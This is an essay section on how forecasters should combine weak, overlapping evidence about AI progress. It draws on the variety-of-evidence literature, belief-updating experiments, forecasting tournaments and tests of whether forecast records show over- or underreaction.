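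Claveau objected that unreliable sources in science are rarely random. They usually have a consistent bias, caused by something like a faulty clock or a sponsor who wants a particular answer, and repeating the measurement repeats the bias. Claveau showed that, with this kind of bias, the thesis holds when we compare fully independent sources with a single shared one. Evidence about AI can be unreliable in either way. Running a noisy benchmark several times helps to rule out luck, but if the answers leaked, the leak will inflate the score on every run.

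Most sources are only partly independent. Claveau found that making such sources more independent could sometimes weaken their support for a hypothesis, but only if each source had less than an 18% chance of being reliable. Landes (2020) replied in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence* that Claveau's measure of partial independence was inconsistent, and that these exceptions disappear with a better one. In *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*, Osimani and Landes then allowed reliable sources to make random errors and biased ones to be right sometimes, and found that the thesis still failed, but over a considerably smaller range of cases. Landes and Destercke (2025) found in *On the value of varied evidence for imprecise probabilities* that it also fails for people who express their beliefs as ranges of probabilities.

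Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, call the thesis an "exception-prone rule of thumb", and one of their examples shows that a second positive report can make a hypothesis less likely. A source with a 75% chance of being reliable gives a positive report on one consequence of a hypothesis, which raises the probability of the hypothesis from 50% to 79%. The same source then gives a positive report on a different consequence, and the probability falls to 67%. Each consequence has only a 33% chance of occurring even if the hypothesis is true, so two positive reports in a row raise the probability that the source is biased towards giving them, from 39% to 67%. A second positive report on the first consequence would have left the hypothesis at 79%. Each report on its own has a likelihood ratio of about 3.7, but the second has a ratio of about 0.54 given the first.

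## How judging items one at a time distorts the total

A forecaster can discount for overlap only after adding up the evidence, and people who dismiss AI releases one at a time never add it up. Psychologists have been studying how people combine evidence since the 1960s, and for decades their experiments mostly suggested that people change their minds too little. More recent experiments, using evidence as weak as most AI news, suggest that people change their minds too much.

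### Habits that lose small evidence

A forecaster who estimates a release's likelihood ratio at 1.1 but ignores it as too small is in effect rounding the ratio to one. After thirty independent releases like this, a forecast that started at 20% is still 20%, when it should be 81%. The forecaster would then accept $25 for a ticket that pays $100 if the short hypothesis comes true, although the ticket is worth about $81.

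Rounding each small update to zero causes little error if the evidence points both ways or the items overlap heavily. If thirty releases each have a 50% chance of success and sixteen succeed, the correct factor is 1.1¹⁶ × 0.9¹⁴ ≈ 1.05, which raises the forecast only from 20% to 20.8%. Thirty successes with a correlation of 0.3 justify a forecast of 25%, so a forecaster who ignores them all is wrong by five points.

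The distortion is worst when a forecaster rounds the likelihood ratio for each success to one but counts the failures, which are easier to notice because they are rarer and carry more weight. Suppose that 26 of thirty models like the flagship in the running example succeed, with a ratio of 1.1 each, and four fail, with a ratio of 0.6 each. The correct combined factor is about 1.5, which raises the forecast to 28%. If the forecaster rounds the success ratios to one, the factor is 0.13, and the forecast falls to 3%.

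Averaging the forecasts also loses evidence. Each of the thirty releases, considered alone, would justify a forecast of 21.6%, and the average of thirty such forecasts is still 21.6%. Each release is new evidence, so it should update the forecast reached after the previous one. Averaging may come naturally because it is a sensible way to combine several people's guesses at the same quantity, such as the number of sweets in a jar.

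People also explain items away. Suppose a release would have a ratio of 1.2 at face value, but there is an even chance that something like leaked test answers makes it worthless as evidence, so its ratio is about 1.1. A forecaster who finds the leak plausible and drops the release is treating an even chance as a certainty. As with the replies to Sinick's six arguments, thirty separate explanations are very unlikely to all be true. A single explanation for all thirty items, such as labs training their models to do well on benchmarks, deserves more attention.

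Finally, a forecaster can respond to every advance by saying they expected it all along. As with METR's time horizon chart, that justifies leaving the forecast unchanged only if both hypotheses predicted the advance equally well. The forecaster may also misremember what they expected. *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (Benjamin, 2018), a survey of research on how people reason about probability, describes hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate after an event how much one knew beforehand.

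For example, suppose that in January a forecaster gives an advance a probability of 88% under the short hypothesis and 60% under the long one. When it happens in June, the ratio is 1.47 and the forecast should rise from 20% to 27%. If the forecaster misremembers having thought it 88% likely under both hypotheses, the ratio becomes 1 and the forecast stays at 20%. Writing down both probabilities in January prevents this.

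### Two positive tests

In *Failing to correctly aggregate signals* (2026), Piccione and Rubinstein studied how people combine two pieces of evidence. They describe a genetic trait that 1% of newborns have and two conditionally independent tests for it. The trait is present in 70% of newborns who test positive on test A and 20% of those who test positive on test B. How likely is a newborn who tests positive on both to have the trait?

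The answer is 98.3%. The starting odds are 1 to 99. Test A alone raises them to 70 to 30, so its likelihood ratio is 70/30 × 99 = 231. Test B alone raises them to 20 to 80, a ratio of 20/80 × 99, or about 25. Multiplying the starting odds by both ratios gives odds of about 58 to 1.

Piccione and Rubinstein put versions of this question to students at New York University and the University of East Anglia, without paying them for accuracy. The three main versions each had 91 to 97 respondents and gave the starting frequency as "a very small proportion" instead of 1%. One version used 80% and 60% tests, and another replaced the newborns with undergraduates who might go on to graduate school. The researchers accepted any answer that would be right for a starting frequency of up to 5%, which meant 91% or more for the 70% and 20% tests. Only 1% to 3% of respondents gave such an answer.

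About 60% used one of four simple formulas. The table shows what each formula gives for the two tests, and what it would give for thirty independent AI releases that would each justify a forecast of 21.6% on its own.

| Method | Two positive tests | Thirty AI releases |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 98.3% | 81% |
| Average the probabilities | 45% | 21.6% |
| Take the highest probability | 70% | 21.6% |
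| Multiply the probabilities | 14% | almost 0% |
| Multiply the chances that the trait is absent, and subtract from 100% | 76% | 99.9% |

None of the formulas uses the starting probability, so none can measure how much a test or a release has added. The last formula's result is too low for the tests and far too high for the releases.

Measured by their likelihood ratios, these tests are strong evidence. A positive result on test B multiplies the odds by 25, and it looks weak only because the trait is so rare that the chance of having it is still only 20%. The study shows that people work with the final probabilities and forget where they started, but with tests this strong it can't show how people treat a ratio of 1.1.

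Another version of the question gives the starting frequency as 20%. A positive result on test B is then uninformative, because 20% of newborns who test positive still have the trait. The correct answer is 70%, which 17% of respondents gave, though some may have just chosen the higher number. Another 16% gave an answer above 70%, as if test B had raised the probability. Similarly, someone who reads that an expert puts the chance of full automation at 20% after a new release can't tell how the release changed the forecast without knowing the expert's previous one.

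Piccione and Rubinstein also worked out what would happen in a society where everyone averages. Each newcomer receives a private signal about which of two equally likely possibilities is true, asks one other person's opinion, and averages the two probabilities. If the signals are wrong one time in three, then in the long run a third of the population gives the truth a probability of 50% or less, however many signals the society has received. They present this as a theoretical exercise, not a realistic model, but forecasters who move halfway towards each other's numbers would lose evidence in the same way.

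### Edwards's poker chips and his machine

Ward Edwards, the psychologist who began this line of research, described two urns full of poker chips. One holds 70% red chips and 30% blue, and the other holds the reverse. Somebody picks an urn at random and draws eight red chips and four blue ones. Most people say there is a 70% or 80% chance that it is the mostly red urn. Each red chip multiplies the odds of the mostly red urn by 7/3 and each blue chip divides them by 7/3, so four more reds than blues make the odds about 30 to 1, which is a 97% chance.

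Edwards called this caution conservatism. He attributed it to people's difficulty in combining pieces of evidence, which they can judge reasonably well one at a time. If so, a machine could do the combining, and in the 1960s Edwards worked on computer programs that took people's judgements of how likely each piece of evidence was under each hypothesis and combined them using Bayes' rule. A forecaster who enters likelihood ratios in a spreadsheet and uses it to multiply them is dividing the work in the same way.

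In a 1968 study by Edwards and three colleagues, participants estimated how likely various reconnaissance reports would be in different situations, such as an impending war. They then saw some reports and revised their beliefs. People in experiments like this typically revised their beliefs less than Bayes' rule required, even when the calculation used their own estimates.

Benjamin is not convinced that this proves the participants moved too little. They may have been unsure of their estimates, and the calculation assumed that the reports were conditionally independent, which researchers usually had not asked about in enough detail to check. That assumption could matter a lot for AI news. Given thirty releases with a ratio of 1.1 each, Edwards's machine would forecast 81%. If the releases had a correlation of 0.1, the right answer would be 34%, and someone who gave it would look very conservative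 compared with the machine.

Rival explanations for conservatism are that people dislike giving answers close to certainty, or that they have wrong ideas about what samples look like. In two small studies, with 24 and 17 participants, people's conclusions closely matched what Bayes' rule would give if their mistaken beliefs about samples were true. If those beliefs are the cause, the error is in the likelihoods, and a machine that multiplied them would reproduce it. This is less of a worry if people judge one item at a time, because they are unlikely to misjudge the chance of drawing a single red chip from an urn that is 70% red.

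### Larger samples and longer sequences

The bigger the sample, the more evidence people tend to lose. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, the psychologists best known for their work on biases in judgement, asked about two decks of cards, one with two thirds of its cards marked *a* and the other with one third. Three groups saw different samples from one of the decks, all with twice as many *a* cards as *b* cards:

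| Sample | Correct probability of the mostly *a* deck | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 *a*, 2 *b* | 80% | 68% |
| 8 *a*, 4 *b* | 94% | 70% |
| 40 *a*, 20 *b* | 99.9999% | 70% |

People seemed to look only at the proportion of *a* cards, but the odds depend on how many more *a* cards there are than *b* cards. A forecaster who sums up a year by saying that about two thirds of the news pointed to short timelines is likely to make the same mistake, because that summary would be the same for six items as for sixty.

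Most experiments found a less extreme version of this. In the data that Benjamin pooled from 16 papers, the weight of evidence in people's answers rose only about 0.2 units for each unit it should have risen, or 0.38 when the experimenters paid for accuracy. But people gave a single chip or card 70% of its proper weight on average, or 86% with payment. Doubling a sample while keeping its proportions should double its weight, but Benjamin estimates that it increased the weight people gave the sample by only about a third.

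Judging items one at a time does no harm in itself, as long as the forecaster carries each result forward. In one model that Benjamin describes, a person who sees 100 signals as a single sample learns far too little from them, but would reach exactly the right answer by updating after each one. This might suggest that a forecaster should judge items one at a time rather than look at the whole year at once.

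People also struggle to carry results forward from one signal to the next. In several experiments, a third to a half of participants did not change their answer after a new signal, which amounts to rounding its likelihood ratio to one. Across eight papers on sequential signals, people gave each new signal about 53% of its proper weight and their previous belief about 88%. Signals in the middle of a sequence also tended to count for less than the first and last ones.

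Keeping only 88% of the previous forecast's weight matters more than it seems to, because the loss repeats at every step. Suppose a forecaster starts at 20% and treats thirty releases, each with a ratio of 1.1, in this way. After the thirtieth, only about 2% of the starting forecast's weight remains, and the new forecast is 59%. This is closer to the correct 81% than 20% is, but mostly because forgetting the starting point pulls any forecast towards even odds. Thirty releases that carried no information would have taken the same forecaster to 49%. Few forecasters can be this forgetful about a number they have published, but someone who keeps their forecast in their head might be.

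### Overreaction to weak signals

The chips in Edwards's example each had a ratio of 2.33, well above what counts as weak evidence here. Augenblick and colleagues surveyed earlier experiments in which people saw one signal of this kind and found none that used a ratio below 1.5. Their own main experiment covered ratios from about 1.02 to 20, which includes the whole range a forecaster is likely to need for AI releases.

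The researchers showed 500 people two decks, one with more diamonds and the other with more spades. A computer chose a deck at random and drew a card, and each participant then gave the probability that it came from each deck. The researchers varied the strength of the evidence by changing the mix of suits. People gave too much weight to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. They treated the weakest evidence as about twice as strong as it was, and switched from overweighting to underweighting at a likelihood ratio of about 1.8.

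The draft version of the paper fits a curve to these results, in which a card with a true weight of *S*, in natural logarithms, has a perceived weight of

0.88 × *S*^0.76

Applied to thirty AI releases and a starting forecast of 20%, the curve gives these results:

| True ratio | Perceived ratio | Correct forecast after 30 | Forecast using perceived ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 1.05 | 31% | 49% |
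| 1.10 | 1.16 | 81% | 95% |

Someone who carefully scored thirty nearly worthless releases could therefore end up with a large update.

Augenblick and colleagues explain the pattern by suggesting that people can usually tell which way a signal points but are unsure how strong it is, so they lean towards a middling value. As a result, they overestimate the strength of weak signals and underestimate that of strong ones. The error was larger among people who did worse on a short reasoning test, and it shrank with practice.

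The same pattern appeared outside the card game. In a second experiment, 500 basketball fans estimated a team's chance of winning as a game went on. They overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, which are weak evidence of who will win, and underreacted to baskets in the fourth, which are much stronger evidence. Prices on a sports betting market, in data covering about 260,000 events, also moved too much early on and too little near the end. So did prices of options on the American stock market, where the reversal came about two weeks before the options expired. Forecasts of full automation by the end of 2030 are still years from being settled, so if AI forecasters behave like these traders, they are more likely to overreact at this stage.

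AI forecasters do not necessarily overreact to weak signals. The theory assumes that people pay attention to the signal, and Augenblick and colleagues say that it does not cover people who ignore very weak information. Participants in an experiment also have to give a number for every card, while a news reader can skip an item. The same reader might therefore give a release no weight when skimming a headline and twice its proper weight when scoring it for a list.

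The other reason is that errors about strength and errors about quantity work against each other. Augenblick and colleagues found that people gave three cards shown at once less weight than one card carrying the same information. That may be partly because everyone saw the single cards first and had become more cautious by the time they saw three together. Nobody seems to have tested thirty signals with a ratio of 1.1, so we don't know which error would be larger.

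Later work makes the prediction even less certain. Bastianello and Imas (2026), in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, argue that the strength of a signal depends on several features of a situation, and that people adjust too little for features they fail to notice. Missing one feature produces the pattern in the card experiment, but missing several can make people overreact to both weak and strong signals. The model in Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, predicts overreaction when the environment is complex and the signals are noisy, conditions that fairly describe AI news.

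### Correlation neglect

A forecaster who gets every ratio right can still overreact by multiplying the ratios of items that overlap. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) tested how people deal with overlap by asking participants to estimate a number using estimates from four computers. One group saw the four estimates directly. The other saw computer A's estimate and three messages, each averaging A's estimate with that of one other computer.

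Suppose computer A estimates 40 and the other three each estimate 80. The second group receives 40, 60, 60 and 60. Anyone who knows how the messages were produced can work out that the other three estimates must be 80 and that the average of all four is 70. Someone who takes the messages at face value averages them and gets 55, because all four messages include A's low estimate.

Enke and Zimmermann scored each participant from 0, for someone who fully corrected for the overlap, to 1, for someone who ignored it. The median score was 0.68 among the 47 people who received overlapping messages, compared with 0.05 among the 47 in the other group. Tripling the payment made no difference, and people did not improve over ten rounds. When the researchers sorted participants into two types, about 17% corrected for the overlap almost perfectly, and the other 83% ignored most of it.

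In a less complex version of the task, the median neglect score fell to zero, so people could make the correction when the problem was simple enough to see. An AI forecaster has a harder task, because nobody supplies a diagram of which articles draw on which source. Someone who read all six articles about METR's study of Anthropic would have to trace each one back to the study before they could correct for the shared source.

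Correlation neglect can push forecasts towards longer timelines as well as shorter ones. In the example with the computers, it pulled the answer towards A's estimate, whatever that was. A forecaster who reads five accounts of the same disappointment could give it too much weight. Forecasts then swing too far in both directions, depending on which stories people repeat most.

### Forecasters who updated often

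The largest body of evidence on real forecasts comes from a tournament that an American intelligence research agency sponsored between 2011 and 2015. In *Small steps to accuracy* (2020), Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues analysed over 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 geopolitical questions, such as whether a president would leave office by a given date. Their main analysis covered 515 people who worked alone and could revise their forecasts at any time.

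They grouped these forecasters by how often they updated and how much they changed their forecasts each time. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is based on a forecast's squared error and runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (completely wrong).

| Pattern of updates | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Small and frequent | 0.29 |
| Large and frequent | 0.37 |
| Small and infrequent | 0.39 |
| Large and infrequent | 0.43 |

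Making small updates and updating often seemed to help in different ways. Forecasters who made small updates had usually started with a better forecast, so they had less to correct. Those who updated often started no better than anyone else but improved more over time. Forecasters who often re-entered the same number were slightly less accurate, which fits the idea that rounding small evidence to zero does some harm.

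The updates described as "small" in this tournament were still fairly large. The average update was 20 percentage points, and the average among superforecasters, the 2% with the best scores each season, was 11 points. Going from 20% to 31% takes a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. The study therefore supports moving in moderate steps, but it provides little evidence on whether forecasters benefit from recording a change of 1.6 points after a single AI release.

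#### What the training trial adds

People who make small updates may just be better forecasters, in which case copying their small updates would not help. The tournament offers some evidence, because the organisers randomly assigned about half the participants to an hour of training each season. The training covered finding base rates, combining information from several sources and updating on news, and it improved accuracy by roughly 8% to 10%. Trained forecasters' updates were also 12% smaller on average. The researchers estimated that the smaller updates accounted for 29% of the gain in accuracy, with a 95% interval from 9% to 55%.

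The random assignment shows that the training improved accuracy and made updates smaller. It is weaker evidence that smaller updates caused the improvement, because update sizes weren't assigned at random. For example, learning to start from a base rate could have improved first forecasts and reduced the need to change them.

Atanasov and colleagues warn against simply telling people to make smaller updates, and the training did not do so. When they recalculated the forecasts with every update shrunk by up to 30%, accuracy got worse by as much as 4%. Making every update 20% to 30% larger improved accuracy by only 0.3%. About 65% of forecasters would have done better with larger updates and 25% with smaller ones. This suggests that forecasters underreacted slightly, although their forecasts moved too much on average according to a different test, based on total movement over time.

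### How far the results apply to AI forecasters

Laboratory experiments have a known right answer because they give people exact proportions and independent draws. AI forecasters have neither. Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy argued in 1973 that these laboratory conditions undermine the whole case for conservatism. Evidence in everyday life usually overlaps, so people may have learned to discount it, and when they apply the same sensible discount to independent draws of poker chips, they appear to underreact.

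If this is right, a forecaster who updates little on thirty AI releases may be allowing for their overlap without knowing it. Benjamin thinks the argument lacks evidence about what everyday information is like, and doubts that it can explain all the experimental results. The results on correlation neglect also count against it. People with a habit of discounting for overlap should have done so when Enke and Zimmermann gave them overlapping messages, but most took the messages at face value. This is not a decisive test, because the task involved averaging numbers rather than updating probabilities.

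The wording of the question may matter too. *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2024) found that, given the same information, the same people underreacted when they inferred the hidden state of the world and overreacted when they revised forecasts of outcomes. Edwards's urn experiments tested inference about a hidden state, so they may be a poor guide to how people forecast an outcome, such as whether AI can fully automate AI research by the end of 2030. A forecaster could instead ask about the hidden state, for example whether progress this year is fast or slow, and then work out what that implies for 2030.

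The tournament's subject matter is closer to AI forecasting, but half its questions closed within 81 days, and forecasters could learn from their scores. Someone forecasting the end of 2030 gets no such feedback. Atanasov and colleagues also caution that their results may not hold in fields where large shifts are far more common, such as clinical drug trials, although the tournament covered sudden developments such as the Arab Spring. The METR report of November 2026 shows that AI forecasters can face large shifts too.

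This evidence doesn't justify a general rule to update more or to update less. In one experiment that Benjamin describes, researchers told participants the correct probability after each of 60 problems, and the participants' underreaction disappeared, mostly within the first ten. But when the researchers gave them a new kind of problem that untrained people tend to get right, they overreacted. They had learned to give more extreme probabilities without getting better at judging evidence. A forecaster who doubles every update after reading about conservatism would be making the same mistake.

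The likely error depends on how the forecaster works. Someone who reads the news and relies on an overall impression will probably miss most of the small items. Listing the items and giving each one a ratio avoids this, but the forecaster will then probably make the ratios too large and multiply items that overlap. Grouping the items by cause before giving them ratios deals with the overlap, though the forecaster still needs a way to check the size of each ratio.

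The card experiment suggests a way to check small ratios. A release with a ratio of 1.1 is as informative as a spade drawn from one of two 1,000-card decks, when one deck has 524 spades and the other has 476. For a ratio of 1.02, the decks have 505 and 495 spades. Before writing down 1.1, the forecaster can ask which pair of decks the release resembles more. People exaggerated the strength of cards like these too, so when the choice is close, 1.02 is the better guess.

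## Judging a forecaster's record of updates

Suppose a forecaster reviews their past forecasts for errors and finds that over a year they raised the probability of the short hypothesis from 20% to 44% in twelve steps of two points, and never lowered it. They may have been underreacting, in which case they should have noticed the trend and gone straight to 44%. But they could have produced the same record by weighing each item correctly, or by repeatedly counting the same news.

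### Whether a steady drift is a mistake

Yudkowsky, who named the rule of conservation of expected evidence, made the critic's complaint in a Facebook post. He described the life of a slightly better reasoner, who had made the whole update six years earlier, as "watching others slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions". He also wondered whether Metaculus, a forecasting website, would get saner answers by asking people what its forecasts would be in three years.

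Gregory Lewis replied that the rule constrains only the average of a person's future forecasts. In his example, a forecaster in January 2022 gives Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election as French president. Because Macron is the favourite, the next piece of news will probably be good for him. Good news would raise the forecast to 63%, and bad news would lower it to 54%. These numbers satisfy the rule if good news is twice as likely as bad, since 2/3 × 63% + 1/3 × 54% = 60%. If Macron wins, the record will probably show a long run of small rises, even if the forecaster made no mistakes.

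Forecasts on questions with a deadline often drift too. If the question is whether a head of state will die before a certain date, the probability should fall slightly each day the leader survives, with a small chance of a sudden jump to 100%. The short hypothesis also has a deadline. Suppose a forecaster gave it 20% at the start of 2026 and thought full automation had the same chance of arriving each month, if it had not arrived already. After a year without it, and with no other news, the forecast should be about 16.3%. Someone who still says 20% has in effect multiplied the odds by 1.28. Few people would spread the risk so evenly, though, and if all of the 20% was for 2029 and 2030, the passing of 2026 alone would not lower the forecast.

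The drift can also run upwards. The essay *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* describes someone who expects an AI catastrophe unless a researcher finds a way to prevent it, and who thinks a solution could come at any time. Each month without a solution raises the probability of catastrophe a little, and a solution would cut it sharply. The essay accepts that some people should update all at once, such as those who relied on a single obstacle that has now gone.

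A steady drift is still some evidence of underreaction. One reader of Lewis's argument guessed that the drift on Metaculus was about twice as likely if its users were sluggish as if they were updating correctly, but admitted that the number was made up. With that ratio, someone who thought there was a 30% chance that users were sluggish would raise it to 46%. Lewis would want a record covering many questions. Events given an 80% chance should happen about 80% of the time, and if people are sluggish, their later forecasts on a question should be more underconfident than their first ones.

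Being ahead of the consensus doesn't prove skill either. Suppose the consensus correctly gives each of ten events a 90% chance, and an overconfident forecaster gives each 99%. Nine of the events happen, and each time the consensus moves towards the overconfident forecaster. But the one miss raises this forecaster's average Brier score to 0.196, which is worse than the consensus's 0.180.

### Drift from repeated news

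A commenter on the same essay pointed out that a steady trend can come from updating repeatedly on overlapping information. For example, a person might hear one acquaintance after another announce that they now believe something, without learning what convinced them. Each announcement deserves some weight, but the person may easily become more confident than the original evidence warrants. Extrapolating the trend would then make the error worse, and the right response is to undo some of the updates.

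In the model with fast and slow progress, the two remedies can move a forecast in opposite directions. After five successes, a forecaster who treats them as independent is at 40%, when the correct forecast is 30%. Someone who mistook the drift for underreaction would recommend an immediate jump to 64% or higher, when the forecast should fall by ten percentage points.

To choose the right remedy, the forecaster has to go back to the reasons for each change and group the changes by cause, because their size and direction aren't enough to settle the choice. If twelve rises came from one lab's models and the articles about them, the forecaster should probably lower the estimate.

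### How likely a forecast should be to double

Conservation of expected evidence also limits how likely a forecaster can think a large rise in their probability is. Carlsmith's general rule, which includes the rule about doubling, is that a person should never think there is more than a 1/*x* chance that their probability will later be *x* times as high. If a forecaster at 20% thought there was a 60% chance of being at 40% next year, those cases alone would contribute 24 points (0.6 × 40) to an average that has to be 20.

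A forecaster who starts at 20% therefore has at most a 47% chance of ever making a large update, to 43%, and at most a 25% chance of ever reaching 80%. The limit on falls is much looser. The same forecaster could have up to an 89% chance of dropping to 10% at some point, because the probability of the long hypothesis would only have to rise from 80% to 90%.

Carlsmith broke this kind of rule himself. He published a 5% estimate of catastrophe from AI by 2070, along with a 65% chance that people would build the relevant systems by then. Together these implied only about an 8% chance of catastrophe if the systems existed. He realised that seeing such systems would frighten him much more than an 8% risk would, so the 5% was too low.

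A timeline forecaster can make the same check before any news arrives. In the running example, two successful flagship models, each with an independent ratio of 1.1, should raise the forecast from 20% to 23%. Suppose the forecaster instead expects to be at 35% after those two successes, which have a probability of about 67%. The average future forecast would then be at least 23%, above the current 20%, even if every other outcome took the forecast to zero. Either 20% is too low or the forecaster expects to overreact. Carlsmith generally trusts his future self, who will know more, but makes an exception for known biases such as a fear of flying.

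People who think an event improbable should usually, but not always, expect their estimate of its probability to fall. Carlsmith describes a boat with an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead, which has a 10% chance of being large enough to kill everyone aboard. The chance of death is therefore 8%. A sign further down the river will appear only if there is no waterfall, so the passengers are 80% sure that they will see no sign and raise their estimate to 10%. Similarly, the flagship model has an 82% chance of raising a forecast of only 20%. In both cases the probable rise is small, and a passenger who jumps to 50% on seeing no sign has broken the rule.

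### Movement and uncertainty

Carlsmith's limit concerns how high a forecast goes, and a record contains more information than that. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, devised a test that uses every change. They measure movement by adding up the squared changes in a probability *p*. They measure uncertainty by *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at a forecast of 50% and zero at certainty. For someone who follows Bayes' rule,

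average movement = average fall in *p*(1 − *p*)

To see why, take a single change from *p* to *q*. The difference between its movement and the fall in uncertainty is

(*q* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*)

By conservation of expected evidence, *q* is equal to *p* on average, so the right-hand side averages zero.

In the flagship example, a success raises the forecast from 20% to 21.6%. This increases the uncertainty by 0.009 because the forecast moves closer to 50%. A failure lowers the forecast to 13.0% and reduces the uncertainty by 0.047. Weighted by the probability of each outcome, uncertainty falls by an average of 0.0011, and the average squared change in the forecast is also 0.0011.

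#### A record that is too smooth

A forecaster who goes from 20% to 98% in 39 steps of two points has a total movement of 39 × 0.02², or about 0.016. Their uncertainty falls from 0.16 to 0.0196, a drop of about 0.140, which is nine times the movement. If this forecaster's records usually look like that, they are probably underreacting, because they are learning a great deal while rarely changing their mind by much.

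A single record like this proves nothing. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe first. Each day without a gaffe raises his chances slightly, so if he never makes one, the forecast climbs smoothly. Forecasts of full automation could climb the same way if progress had to get past many obstacles, any one of which could stop it. Suppose that at each step the forecast either rises by two points or falls to zero. A correct forecaster would then climb all the way from 20% to 98% with probability 0.20 / 0.98, or about one time in five. The other four times, the forecast would fall to zero, and those falls would supply the movement missing from the smooth climb.

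A single record can fail the test by showing too much movement, but only in extreme cases. For a question that starts at 20% and is eventually settled, Augenblick and Rabin's formula gives at most a 5% chance of total movement above about 2.2. A forecaster would need nearly 220 ten-point changes to reach that total.

#### Testing many records

The test becomes useful with many questions. Across 200 independent questions that start at 50% and are eventually settled, total movement should average 50, with at least a 95% chance of falling between 14.6 and 85.4. With 20 questions, this cautious version of the test sets no lower limit. Augenblick and Rabin prefer a more powerful version based on a normal approximation, but recommend it only when total movement is at least 3. Questions that start at 20% produce an average movement of 0.16 each, so a forecaster would need about 19 of them to reach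 that threshold. Someone with a single forecast about 2030 can't be tested this way, but a preset list of questions that close every year would soon provide enough records.

When Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 forecasters and nearly 300 geopolitical questions, movement was 20% greater than the fall in uncertainty. People who moved a lot on one question tended to move a lot on others. This counts against the idea that forecasters are generally sluggish, but it does not show which mistake they made, because overreacting to news and forgetting part of one's previous forecast both produce too much movement. Forecasters could therefore underreact to each item and still move too much overall.

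Greenblatt's forecasts are one of the few suitable AI records, because they give probabilities for a fixed deadline. His probability of full automation by the end of 2028 fell from about 25% to 15% in August 2025, then rose to about 26% in early 2026. Movement (the sum of the squared changes) was 0.022, while uncertainty (p(1 − p)) rose by 0.005. Movement should average 0.1875 by the time a question that starts at 25% resolves, so these two changes amount to about an eighth of that. This is not obviously too much or too little for just over a year.

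### How many small changes to expect

The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how often a forecast should change. In *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, Thomas Kwa imagines a probability of catastrophe from AI that starts at 50% and moves up or down by one point at a time until it reaches 0% or 100%. The squared changes must add up to 0.25 on average, and each step contributes 0.01², or 0.0001, so the forecast takes 2,500 steps on average. If the evidence arrives evenly over ten years, that is four or five changes a week.

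For a forecast that starts at 20%, with the answer due in five years, the averages are:

| Size of each change | Average number of changes | If spread evenly over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1,600 | 6 a week |
| 2 points | 400 | 3 every two weeks |
| 5 points | 64 | 1 a month |
| 10 points | 16 | 3 a year |

Near 20%, a one-point rise requires a likelihood ratio of only about 1.06. If Kwa's model is right, a forecaster should expect a steady supply of weak evidence, and a forecast that never moves needs explaining. The table can also show that a forecast moves too much. One reader of Kwa's post, whose probability of catastrophe often moved by five points within one to three weeks, used the same calculation and concluded that these changes were too large.

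Lawrence Chan objected that the average number of steps can be far from the typical number. A forecast that starts at 1% and moves one point at a time takes an average of 99 steps to reach 0% or 100%, but half the time it reaches 0% on the first step. The average also falls with the square of the step size, so a forecast that starts at 50% and moves ten points at a time takes only 25 steps on average. Chan's most extreme case is someone who gives a 50% chance of catastrophe, spread evenly over the next ten years, and expects no warning. Their forecast would typically move by about a tenth of a point a week, and would make a larger jump only if the catastrophe happened.

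After discussing it, the two published a joint position. They agreed that changes of a point or more in most weeks are consistent with rational updating under reasonable assumptions, including when a few big events account for up to half the total variance. They also agreed that Chan's no-warning case almost never describes a sufficiently smart forecaster. Kwa thinks AI provides many good reasons for small updates, but Chan is unsure whether most people are in a position to make them.

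Neither recommends aiming for a one-point change every week, because focusing on individual news articles is a poor way to forecast. They say that superforecasters make many small updates, but the average superforecaster update in the geopolitical tournament was 11 points, so there is little evidence for weekly one-point changes. A forecaster could instead list each week's items, group them, and revise the number once a month or once a quarter. This would produce fewer, larger changes without discarding any evidence.

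### Experts and superforecasters since 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026 how important AI will be to society by 2040. Respondents used a ten-level scale devised by Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity is at level 8 and agriculture is at level 9. Among the 264 people who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

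These changes may be reasonable, even though they look small for nine months of rapid progress. Under a version of Augenblick and Rabin's rule for expected values, the average squared change must equal the average fall in variance. Suppose a respondent's uncertainty about the level in 2040 has a standard deviation of 1.2, and information arrives evenly over the 15 years. Nine months is a twentieth of that time, so the typical change should be about 1.2 / √20, or 0.27 of a level. The observed averages are on either side of this figure.

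Some panellists also moved further than the averages show, in both directions. While 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. If everyone were slowly following the same evidence, we would expect fewer large falls.

#### The time-horizon forecasts

LEAP's forecasts of METR's time horizon are better evidence of underreaction. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. In May, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, already above the public's median.

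Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December implies a doubling time of about seven months. That matches the long-run doubling time of around 210 days in Greenblatt's August 2025 Redwood Research post, but the doubling time in 2025 had been nearer 135 days. The median expert therefore seems to have forecast as if the recent acceleration would not last. Each measurement since 2024 was weak evidence of a faster trend, because any one model's result might be a fluke, but together the measurements were much stronger evidence.

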